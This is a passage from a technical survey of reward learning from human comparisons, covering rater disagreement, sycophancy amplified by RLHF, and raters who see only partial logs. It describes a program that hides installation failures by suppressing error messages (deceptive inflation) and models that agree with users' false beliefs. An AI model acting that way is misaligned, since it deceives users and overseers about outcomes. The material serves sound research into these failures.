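The margin rule depends on the ties being real. They were real in these experiments because the team made each tie by replacing only the spurious fields of a response or removing only its emojis. If annotators declare the ties, some pairs will differ in quality. A reasonably good reward model would have large margins on many of those pairs, so the rule would select them more often than random selection would, and random labels on them would train the model to ignore a real difference.

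## Raters who disagree with one another

In the case of the missing causal feature, raters responded to a property of the response that was missing from the reward model's input. The input can also lack information about the rater. Suppose raters have different utilities, the developer pools their comparisons, and the reward model receives only the prompt and the responses. The model must then give each response a single score, even though raters value it differently.

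Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the criterion the rater was applying. In their model, a rater with hidden context z values response a at u(a, z) and always picks the response with the higher value, or picks at random with equal probability if the values are equal. The win rate P(a beats b) is the average of these choices over all contexts.

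Their main example is a company that trains an assistant to help students apply to college. The company asks its customers which responses they prefer, and some responses mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and slightly prefer responses about other things, so training on their preferences makes the assistant mention the grant less often. This benefits the majority a little, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

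### Votes and strength of preference

The problem arises because a vote doesn't record how strongly the rater prefers one option. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A by 1 unit, 30% prefer B by 10, and everyone votes without noise. A wins 70% of comparisons, so the fitted reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in A's favour. But B has the higher mean utility, by 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3 units. If the minority preferred B by 1,000 units, the fitted gap would still be 0.85.

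Adding Bradley–Terry noise within each group changes this, because raters with weak preferences then vote less consistently than raters with strong ones. The table keeps the two groups and the 1-to-10 ratio but varies the size of both gaps.

| Gap for the 70% who prefer A | Gap for the 30% who prefer B | A's win rate | Fitted gap, A minus B | Gap in mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no noise | 10, no noise | 70% | 0.85 | −2.3 |
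| 1 | 10 | 51% | 0.05 | −2.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 44% | −0.25 | −1.15 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 45% | −0.21 | −0.23 |

In the last row the learned reward is nearly right. The logistic curve is almost straight at small utility gaps, so averaging the raters' probabilities is almost the same as averaging their utilities. At large gaps the curve flattens, and a rater who cares ten times as much as another votes only slightly more consistently. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO depends on the same approximation, because it would recover the mean utility of a mixed population only if the average of the raters' logistic probabilities equalled the logistic function of their average utility gap.

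### Why the fit ranks responses by Borda count

With more than two responses, the learned reward also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this reward ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another response drawn at random. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival lower.

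The theorem assumes unlimited data, a separate score for every response, and pairs drawn uniformly. It also allows a penalty on large scores, with strength λ, which guarantees that finite scores exist. With that penalty, the earlier condition that predicted wins match actual wins becomes, for each response a,

λ r(a) + Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c P(a beats c)

where the sums run over all responses, and a comparison of a with itself adds ½ to both sides. The right side is the Borda count times a constant, plus ½. Now replace r(a) on the left with a variable t. The result, λt + Σ_c σ(t − r(c)), is the same function of t for every response, and it always rises with t. A response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

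For example, suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, again without noise.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

The model ranks B first and predicts that B would beat A 58% of the time, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. Including C raises B relative to A because everyone prefers B to C, while 40% of raters prefer C to A. Without C, the fitted gap between A and B would be 0.41 in A's favour.

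Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO and to other ways of drawing the pairs. If the developer draws both responses independently from some distribution, the implicit reward ranks responses by their chance of being preferred to another response from that distribution. The theorem doesn't cover a linear or neural reward model whose scores can't take arbitrary values. Such a model is misspecified in two ways, so it may not even reproduce the Borda ranking.

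### When the ranking matches mean utility

Disagreement doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider how far each response's utility deviates from its mean as the context varies. If these deviations are independent and identically distributed across responses, the learned reward ranks responses by mean utility, apart from a few unusual distributions. Ordinary inattention might satisfy this condition. Differences in income don't, because they affect the utility of a response about student aid far more than that of one about essay deadlines.

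Borda count can rank options differently from mean utility even when the majority agrees with mean utility on every pair. Suppose 60% of raters value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values C at 2. The mean utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time, so every majority agrees with mean utility. But the Borda counts are 0.6 for A and 0.65 for B, so B ranks first.

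Fitting the same noiseless votes in a different way cannot solve the problem in general. Suppose every rater values A at 0. In one population, half the raters value B at 3 and half at −1, so B's mean utility is 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so its mean utility is −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so an algorithm given only the votes must return the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong for at least one.

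### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a method for at least detecting hidden context, which they call distributional preference learning. The reward model outputs a distribution of utilities for each response instead of one score. In the simpler version it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts

P(a beats b) = Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

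where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced utilities. If half the raters love a response and half hate it, it wins about half its comparisons against good and bad opponents alike. A large standard deviation can reproduce this pattern, which no single score can.

The first test of the method used responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, the utility of response a was a in every context. From 0.8 upwards, it was 2a in half the contexts and 0 in the other half, so the mean was still a. The Borda count rises to 0.9 just below the threshold, then drops to 0.45 at the threshold. It reaches only 0.55 at a = 1, even though that response has the highest mean utility. An ordinary reward model followed the Borda count closely, and the distributional models assigned high variance to responses above 0.8.

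The language-model test was about jailbreaks, prompts written to make a chatbot produce harmful content. In HH-RLHF, raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained on both could infer the criterion from the prompt, so the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as a reward model. The jailbreak rate is the share of jailbreak prompts on which the model scored a harmful response above a safe one.

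| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten utilities | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

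The cautious versions score a response by the 1st percentile of its distribution. Suppose one response is helpful but dangerous, so its distribution has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Their 1st percentiles are −1.5 and 0.3, so the refusal scores higher.

The models also detected the mixture. In the simpler version, differences in the mean between responses explained 89% of the variation in utility when the team trained on helpfulness data alone and 77% when it trained on harmlessness data alone, but only 53% when it trained on the combined data.

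The 2023 experiment supports the idea, although the team had to create much of the hidden context by relabelling. The best cautious model nearly halved the ordinary model's jailbreak rate but was two points less accurate on helpfulness. The method also can't detect every kind of disagreement. If two equal groups have exactly opposite utilities, raters split evenly on every pair. Equal means then fit the data perfectly whatever the standard deviations are, so the comparisons contain no information about how strongly the groups disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not establish when the estimated distributions are accurate.

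### How much average utility the fit can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a ratio they call distortion, which is the highest mean utility any choice could achieve divided by the mean utility of what the method selects. They take the worst case over all populations and assume unlimited data. A distortion of 5 means that in some population the method achieves a fifth of the mean utility available.

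In one model, every utility lies between 0 and 1, and a rater prefers x to y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))). A larger k means more consistent raters. If their choices had no noise, the distortion of Borda count would be infinite, because a large majority could prefer A by almost nothing while a minority gained a great deal from B. With noise, a majority that is almost indifferent votes almost at random.

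Some loss is still unavoidable. Take k = 10, and let 4.8% of raters value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 95.2% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The few strong votes for it then exactly balance the many weak ones against it, and every pair splits evenly. Its mean utility is five times that of any other response, but if each rater gives a single comparison, no method can find it except by guessing. In general, Gölz and colleagues show that no method can guarantee a distortion below

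D = (k/2) · (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

They prove that Borda count's distortion is at most D².

| Consistency k | Chance that a rater with the largest possible gap picks the preferred response | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

For large k, Borda count's distortion is at least about k, roughly twice the best possible value. The game-theoretic methods that look for a Nash equilibrium achieve D exactly. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues bound the logistic curve by straight lines, which gives

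P(x beats y) − ½ ≤ k · (¼ U(x) − ℓ U(y)), with ℓ = (σ(k) − ½)/k

where U is mean utility. The equilibrium mixture wins at least half the time against any opponent, including the choice with the highest mean utility. So ¼ U(mixture) must be at least ℓ U(best), and the ratio of the two utilities is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D.

The result for the ordinary pipeline is much worse when training must keep the language model close to its reference model. Suppose k is 10 and there are three responses. Nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one rater in 1,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Because of that one rater, B beats C slightly more often than A does. If C appears in the data more than about 1,100 times as often as A or B, this advantage outweighs the majority's clear preference for A over B, and B scores higher than A. This does no harm if the language model can produce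 C. But if the reference model almost never writes C, the limit on KL divergence leaves a choice between A and B, and training favours B, whose mean utility is a hundredth of A's.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss can grow exponentially with k. Their construction needs the compared responses to be very different from those the reference model writes. They leave open how large the loss can be in the ordinary pipeline when the two distributions match, as they roughly do when developers sample pairs from the model they are about to train. Distortion is also a worst case over populations, so a high value doesn't show that typical populations lose much. If the two responses in a pair aren't sampled independently, the loss can be arbitrarily large. Gölz and colleagues raise this as a concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes and shows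 new and highly ranked models more often.

### Identifying rater types

A developer who knew the types of rater and how common each one is could calculate mean utility or train a separate model for each type. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) ask when a developer can infer the types and their frequencies from anonymous data. They assume that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that vary from rater to rater.

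We can't always recover raters' weights from one comparison per rater. If half the raters have weights w and half have −w, the probability that the first response wins is ½σ(w · d) + ½σ(−w · d) = ½. This is true for every w, so collecting comparisons from more raters doesn't help identify w.

Asking each rater to pick the best of three responses separates these cases. Suppose the responses are 0, 1 and 2 units long, and half the raters like length while the other half dislike it equally. As the weight on length grows, both groups pick the middle response less often. Two comparisons from the same rater also help, if the developer knows that the same rater made both, because a rater who likes length will tend to pick the longer response both times. The last column gives the chance that a rater picks the longer response both times or the shorter response both times when the lengths differ by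 one unit.

| Weight on length | Longer response wins a comparison | Middle response chosen from three | Same rater makes the same choice twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| ±1 | 50% | 24% | 61% |
| ±2 | 50% | 12% | 79% |

Chidambaram and colleagues go further than this example, using a 2012 result from econometrics to show that single choices from three options determine the whole distribution of weights if the features vary enough and there are unlimited raters. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) states that identification requires rankings of three or more responses. This claim is too strong if the developer records which comparisons came from the same rater, as the last column shows. The proof that pairs are not enough for identification covers only the case of one comparison per rater.

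The training method that Chidambaram and colleagues propose uses such records. It alternates between estimating how likely each rater is to belong to each type and training one language model per type on the comparisons, weighted by those probabilities. If two types are equally common and put weights of +1 and −1 on length, a rater who once chooses a response that is one unit longer has a 73% probability of being the type that likes length. After three such choices out of three, the probability is 95%. A further step combines the models into one that minimises the largest loss any type suffers compared with having its own model.

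Another, simpler explanation for an even split is that nobody cares about length and everyone guesses, as in the first row of the table. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies this ambiguity between lasting differences among raters and ties hidden by a forced choice. The distinction matters to a developer because either answer will do if raters are indifferent, but any single answer disappoints half of them if they are divided. Letting raters mark a tie would help distinguish the two cases.

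### Is Borda count a defect?

Shirali and colleagues treat the Borda ranking as an error and argue that the target should be mean utility. They start from the fact that comparisons don't determine the zero point of each rater's utility. A rule such as maximising the utility of the worst-off rater depends on these arbitrary zeros, whereas a weighted average ranks responses the same way wherever the zeros are. Equal weights are then the natural choice. But the theorem covers only rules that score a response from the raters' utilities for that response alone. Borda count also uses the raters' utilities for the alternatives, and Shirali and colleagues note that the zeros don't affect it either, so their argument rules out several rivals to mean utility but not Borda count.

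Their more practical objection is that the ranking depends on which responses are compared. In one example, there are two equally common types of rater. One values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. When the first two responses are equally common in the data, raising the third's share from 2% to 4% makes the first response rank top instead of the second. The lead is tiny both times, as in the example with the copied response, so the change matters mainly to a system that always picks the highest-scoring response.

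They also object that Borda count promotes mediocre responses. Suppose one type of rater values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. A second type has the reverse tastes, and a third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Mean utility is 1.33 for the long and short summaries and 1 for the medium one, yet the medium summary has the highest Borda count. Whether this is a fault depends on one's values, since all three types place some value on the medium summary, while two of them place none on the long one. The medium summary wins only 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so the fitted scores are almost equal.

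Shirali and colleagues found such a conflict in real opinions as well as invented examples. They used a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, and estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from the answers. Borda count ranked the third of the four answers first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group, while mean utility favoured "not at all likely". A moderate change in the mix of opponents changed the Borda winner. It is less clear that this matters for a chatbot, since respondents were reporting their own plans and nobody needed one answer to serve them all.

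Siththaranjan and colleagues are more ambivalent. They prove that a response's Borda count equals the share of alternatives that each rater values less, averaged over raters. Each rater's share lies between 0 and 1, so all raters have the same range of influence. This is why the Borda count fails the low-income students, whose stakes are unusually high. But the equal range also limits the influence of a small group with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous. *The Sign Estimator* emphasises the drawback, arguing that the standard fit gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

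Averaging utilities across raters requires a common scale. Under Bradley–Terry noise, the scale of a rater's estimated utilities depends on how consistently they answer. If two raters care equally about a question but one answers carefully and the other in a hurry, the careful one will appear to have larger utilities and will count for more in the average. Percentiles avoid this problem in the noiseless model because they use only how each rater orders the options.

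Among rules that give points for rank, Borda count is also the only one that a developer can calculate from pairwise win rates. Suppose one rater ranks three responses B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if the rankings were A, B, C and C, B, A. But a rule that counts first places gives a tie between B and C in the first case and between A and C in the second, so it can't be calculated from pairwise data alone. Some rules that don't give points for rank can also be calculated from win rates. Copeland's rule, for example, counts how many rivals a response beats by a majority, and would put A first in the example with 60% and 40% of raters.

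Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. In that example, if just over a third of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall below 0.6 and A would rank first. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that hardly any voting rule is fully immune to such tactics, but this tactic is easy to find because raters only have to rate the strongest rival as low as possible.

The dependence on opponents is the hardest part to defend. Candidates in an election are publicly listed and fixed before anyone votes, but those in a preference dataset are whatever responses the language model happened to write, and few developers choose their samples with a voting rule in mind. A developer who first fits a general preference model can choose the opponents and the rule deliberately, by calculating Borda counts against a stated set of opponents or by applying a rule such as Copeland's.

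## Raters who are biased or see only part of the outcome

Collecting more comparisons averages out mistakes that raters make independently, but if all raters make the same mistake, the reward model learns it with higher confidence. Researchers have used toy models to study two of these shared mistakes: favouring responses because they agree with the user, and judging an outcome from an incomplete record of it.

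### How a taste for agreement enters the reward

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace sycophancy from the raters' comparisons to the trained model's behaviour. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, they divide the responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct them.

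Suppose a correction has a true utility of 1 and an agreeing response has a true utility of 0, but every rater adds 1.3 to the agreeing response, perhaps because agreement feels supportive. Raters then choose as if the agreeing response were worth 0.3 more than the correction. Under Bradley–Terry noise, they prefer the agreeing response 57% of the time, compared with 27% for unbiased raters.

With unlimited data, the reward model learns the gap of 0.3 exactly. None of the usual checks would reveal a problem. Predicted win rates match the observed ones, the preferences contain no cycles, and the held-out accuracy of 57% is the highest any reward model could achieve on these labels. A reward model that had learned the true utility would score 43%.

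Agreeing responses usually vary in quality, and so do corrections. Only mixed pairs, with one response of each kind, determine how the two groups compare. For each mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues take the logarithm of the odds that the agreeing response wins, then average over pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, each log-odds is the difference between the two responses' rewards, so the average equals the mean reward of agreeing responses minus the mean reward of corrections.

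They interpret a positive average as bias in the raters, but raters can be biased without producing a positive gap. If the raters in the example added only 0.5 for agreement, the learned gap would be −0.5 when it should be −1. Training would still make the model less sycophantic, but not by as much as it should.

If no set of scores fits the preferences exactly, the reward gap can be smaller than the average log-odds. The shortfall is at most ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error in the predicted win rates on mixed pairs, and all true and predicted win rates on those pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, the shortfall is at most about 0.22, so average log-odds of 0.3 would still guarantee a positive gap. Shapira and colleagues also construct an example of four responses with very inconsistent preferences, where the average log-odds is 0.32 and the reward gap is −0.07.

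Raters may also prefer a response that agrees with a user's misconception because they share it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that the bias is strongest when users rate responses to their own prompts, but they did not test this.

### From a small gap to a large change in behaviour

As in the derivation of DPO, further training gives each response a probability proportional to p₀(y) · e^(k r(y)), where k is 1/β and p₀ is the reference model, here called the base model. A higher k means stronger optimisation. Let A be 1 for an agreeing response and 0 for a correction. The new rate of agreement is the base model's average of A · e^(kr), divided by its average of e^(kr), which is Z. Subtracting the old rate gives

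change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(kr)) / Z

where the covariance is over the base model's responses. Agreement rises exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average e^(kr) than corrections. For small k, e^(kr) is close to 1 + kr, and the change is approximately

k · Cov(A, r) = k · a(1 − a) · (mean reward gap)

where a is the base model's rate of agreement. If the base model agrees half the time, the gap is 0.3 and k is 2, the change is 2 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15, so agreement rises from 50% to 65%. If all agreeing responses have the same score, and so do all corrections, the exact calculation multiplies the odds of agreement by e^0.6, or 1.82, which gives 64.6%.

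| Agreement in the base model | After training with k = 2 | After training with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 95% |
| 10% | 17% | 69% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 17% |

In the top right cell, raters who prefer agreement 57% of the time produce a model that agrees 95% of the time. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect almost disappears when the base model is confident enough to ignore the user's opinion, because a(1 − a) is then close to zero. This protection seems limited, though, because strong optimisation can make a rare behaviour common, as in the bottom row.

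When scores vary, the gap between the mean scores predicts the direction of the change only under weak optimisation. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 5. Agreement then has the higher mean by 0.75. Starting from 50%, agreement rises to about 53% at k = 0.3, then falls to 25% at k = 1, because the few excellent corrections dominate the average of e^(kr).

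The mean gap can also favour correction when raters usually choose agreement. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections 65% of the time, but the other 10% are so bad that they win only one comparison in a thousand. Raters then choose the agreeing response in 58.5% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds are −0.13. Shapira and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that a high win rate for agreement does not guarantee a positive gap. In this example, though, the negative gap correctly predicts a fall in agreement only for k below about 0.06. At k = 1, the trained model almost never produces the terrible responses, and agreement has risen from 50% to 63%.

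For Best-of-N selection, the change in agreement is N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the base model's responses that score no higher than a given one. The change depends only on how the scores rank the responses. If the base model agreed half the time and every agreeing response scored above every correction, picking the best of four would give 94% agreement whether the gap in scores was 0.3 or 0.001.

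### A penalty that stops the increase

Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest correction that keeps agreement from rising above its rate in the base model. They measure the size of a correction by the KL divergence from the model that ordinary training would produce. The solution is to subtract a constant λ from the reward of every agreeing response:

λ = max(0, (1/k) · log(M₁/M₀))

where M₁ is the average of e^(kr) over the base model's agreeing responses and M₀ is the same average over its corrections. In the first example M₁/M₀ is e^0.6, so λ is 0.6/2 = 0.3 and agreement stays at 50%. The penalty is the same for all agreeing responses, so whatever training learned about quality within each group is unaffected.

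This prevents amplification but doesn't remove the bias. The raters added 1.3 for agreement, and a penalty of 0.3 only makes the reward for confirming a false belief equal to the reward for correcting it. Subtracting the full 1.3 would reduce agreement to 12%. A developer can calculate the 0.3 from the learned reward but not the 1.3, because the comparisons don't separate the raters' bias from true utility.

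The penalty also has to apply only where the user is wrong, or it would teach the model to contradict users who are right. Developers therefore need to identify false beliefs in prompts and agreement in responses, and both are often implicit. A model trained against an automatic detector of agreement may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. A separate λ for each prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues derive a single value that holds the average rate constant, although the rate can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. They did not test the penalty, but they cite 2024 experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under Best-of-N selection.

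### How common the gaps are in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using three public models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The prompts were factual questions from the SycophancyEval benchmark in which the user either suggests an answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate.

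Agreeing responses had a higher average reward than correcting responses on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The team then separated the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied Best-of-N selection to responses from another language model, based on Llama 3. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one. This is partly to be expected, because the same reward model supplied both the gap and the selection, but it indicates that a gap measured on one model's responses can carry over to another's. A version of the Llama model further trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the original across all prompts, but comparing one pair of models can't isolate the reward as the cause. Both tests concern the direction of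 the drift, and the team does not compare its size with the formula's prediction.

The estimate of 30–40% is also rough. The instruction to support the user changes a response's tone as well as its content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may come from a preference for an encouraging style. Their list of prompt templates includes one in which the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing with the user in that case would not be sycophantic.

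### Raters who see only the log

Raters in the sycophancy example could read everything they were judging, but a rater who judges a program that acts on a computer may see only a log or a final report. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that such a rater gives a probability to each course of events that could have produced the log, and values the log at the average true utility, weighted by those probabilities. The rater then compares two logs with Bradley–Terry noise. If a given course of events always produces the same log, the fitted reward measures how good an outcome looks to the rater, and further training maximises that.

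In the main example, a program installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The program can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages, which subtracts 1 more. A log that shows only the driver installation has two possible explanations. The program may have stopped after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, or it may have hidden a failure, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5.

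A rater who thinks the two equally likely values this log at −2. A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so the rater prefers a hidden failure to a visible one. If half of all attempts succeed, logging everything is worth ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5, and the rater values it correctly. Suppressing errors is worth ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3.0, but the rater values it at ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5. The last two columns below give a second case, in which only 10% of attempts succeed and the rater suspects a hidden failure with 90% probability.

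| After installing the drivers | True utility, first case | Looks like | True utility, second case | Looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log everything | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, suppress errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training selects the program that suppresses errors. In the second, the best choice is to stop, but a suspicious rater mistakes stopping for a hidden failure. Training then selects a program that logs everything while making an attempt that will probably fail. This loses 3.5 units of utility but avoids the rater's suspicion.

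### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define these two failures using the rater's errors. An outcome's overestimation error is how much better it looks to the rater than it is, or zero if it doesn't look better. Its underestimation error is how much worse it looks than it is, or zero if it doesn't look worse. They average each error over the outcomes produced by a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions.

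A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the truly best policy and also looks better to the rater. In the first case, suppressing errors raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent value from 3.5 to 4.5. A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the truly best policy and also a lower true utility. In the second case, making the attempt and logging everything lowers the underestimation error from 5.4 to 0 and the true utility from 1 to −2.5. Neither definition requires the program to have intentions or beliefs about the rater.

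At least one of the two must occur whenever training on appearances selects a policy that isn't truly best and the truly best policy isn't among those that look best. The reason is simple arithmetic. For any policy,

apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

The selected policy looks better than the best policy but is worth less, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. This can happen only if the rater overestimates more or underestimates less. The argument doesn't depend on the details of the rater's beliefs, so it applies to careful and careless raters alike. It also applies to DPO, which learns from the same comparisons.

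A more suspicious rater can help. In the first case, suppressing errors no longer looks best once the rater's suspicion exceeds 5/6, because a log that reports only the drivers then looks worse than a visible failure. But if the chance of success is above zero and below one third, no level of suspicion makes stopping look best. If the attempt fails, suppressing errors produces the same log as stopping would, and if it succeeds, the log is better, so suppressing errors always looks at least as good.

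The error disappears if the rater knows exactly which policy is running and reasons perfectly about it. A rater who knew that the program suppresses errors would be certain that a log listing only the drivers meant a failure, and would correctly value suppression at 3.0. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

### When modelling the rater's beliefs recovers the reward

A developer who knows the raters' beliefs could build them into the fit. The reward model would then predict choices from the average reward over everything the rater thinks may have happened. Lang and colleagues show how this can work in a second example, where a program installs Python and then may add the numerical package NumPy. Installing NumPy adds 5 to the reward if it succeeds and subtracts 1 if it fails, and half of all attempts succeed. By default, the log shows only failures. A verbose setting shows successes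 too, but the user dislikes the long output, so a success is then worth only 4.

When the log mentions only Python, a trusting rater might think it 90% likely that NumPy was installed silently. Doing nothing then appears to add 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so ordinary training selects a program that skips NumPy. If the rater thinks a silent install is only 10% likely, doing nothing appears to add 0.5, and ordinary training selects the verbose setting. That setting adds 1.5 on average, although the default setting would add 2.

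Suppose the developer knows that the rater's trust is 90%. The developer can work out how much Python adds by comparing logs with a visible failure that include Python with those that don't. The rater scores the log that mentions only Python 4.5 higher than the value of Python alone, so a silent success must add 4.5/0.9 = 5. The developer can therefore recover the true reward even though the rater never saw whether NumPy was there.

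The CUDA example doesn't allow this, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the program was set to suppress errors. The rater's choices therefore reveal only an average of the reward for success with full logging and the reward for success with errors suppressed. If the rater thinks the two settings are equally likely, rewards of 10 and 10 predict the same choices as rewards of 0 and 20. A learner that settled on the second pair would suppress errors, even if its model of the rater were perfect.

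In general, the comparisons determine the true utility of every outcome, up to a constant, if and only if every reward function that changes those utilities also changes their average under at least one of the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity. In their small simulations, ordinary training chose the wrong policy in all four settings, and modelling the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three. They attribute one of those three to luck, because their theory predicts ambiguity in that setting. The two clear successes were in the NumPy example, where the learner knew the simulated rater's beliefs and choice probabilities exactly.

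They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered reward. How small the errors must be depends on the problem. If the rater's trust in the NumPy example is 10% but the developer assumes 20%, the recovered value of a silent success is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 instead of 5. The default setting then seems to add only 0.75, so the learner goes back to the verbose one, as it does whenever the assumed trust is above 12.5%.

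### Beliefs about features, and hidden states

Nobody can list a rater's probability for every sequence of events on a real computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these probabilities with features, as in a linear reward model. True utility is a weighted sum of the features an outcome has, and the rater's judgement is the same weighted sum of the features the rater believes it has. In the paper's example, raters watching a video of a simulated robot hand from 2017 sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. An ordinary learner rewards holding the hand there, while one given the raters' beliefs would reward grasping.

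The ambiguity then resembles the one caused by two perfectly correlated features. If a rater always believes that code with a tidy report is correct and code with an untidy report is incorrect, their choices reveal only the combined weight of tidiness and correctness. An outcome that the rater recognised as tidy but incorrect would separate the two weights. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs together span all the combinations of features that can occur.

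The developer's list of features doesn't have to match the rater's. A richer list also works if it leaves no ambiguity of its own and a linear map can convert it into the rater's features in a way that is consistent with the rater's beliefs about each observation. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal features of a large language model might work, but their paper is theoretical and they have not tested this.

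Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that has to infer a hidden state, such as a user's goals, from a sequence of observations. The learner's model of how the state changes is also an estimate, so its beliefs are slightly wrong at every step, and they examine whether these errors accumulate.

Their answer depends on two overlaps between 0 and 1. One, κ_P, is the smallest overlap between the distributions of next states from any two current states. The other, κ_Φ, is the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. If

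α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ)

is below 1, the expected error in the beliefs never exceeds 1/(1 − α) times a bound on the error introduced in one step. With overlaps of 0.8 and 0.5, α is 0.5 and the multiplier is 2. With overlaps of 0.5 and 0.5, α is 1.25 and the theorem gives no guarantee. The condition requires hidden states to lose their influence quickly. It fails in the CUDA example, where some pairs of states have no possible next state in common.

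Zolnouri and Cayci then bound the error in the learned reward by three terms: sampling error, error from the inexact model of the hidden state, and bias from regularisation. More comparisons shrink the sampling error towards zero, but they don't correct the model of the hidden state. The bound assumes the true process belongs to the family of models the learner can fit, so it covers imprecise estimates but not a fundamentally wrong model of the user.

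### What has to be known about the rater

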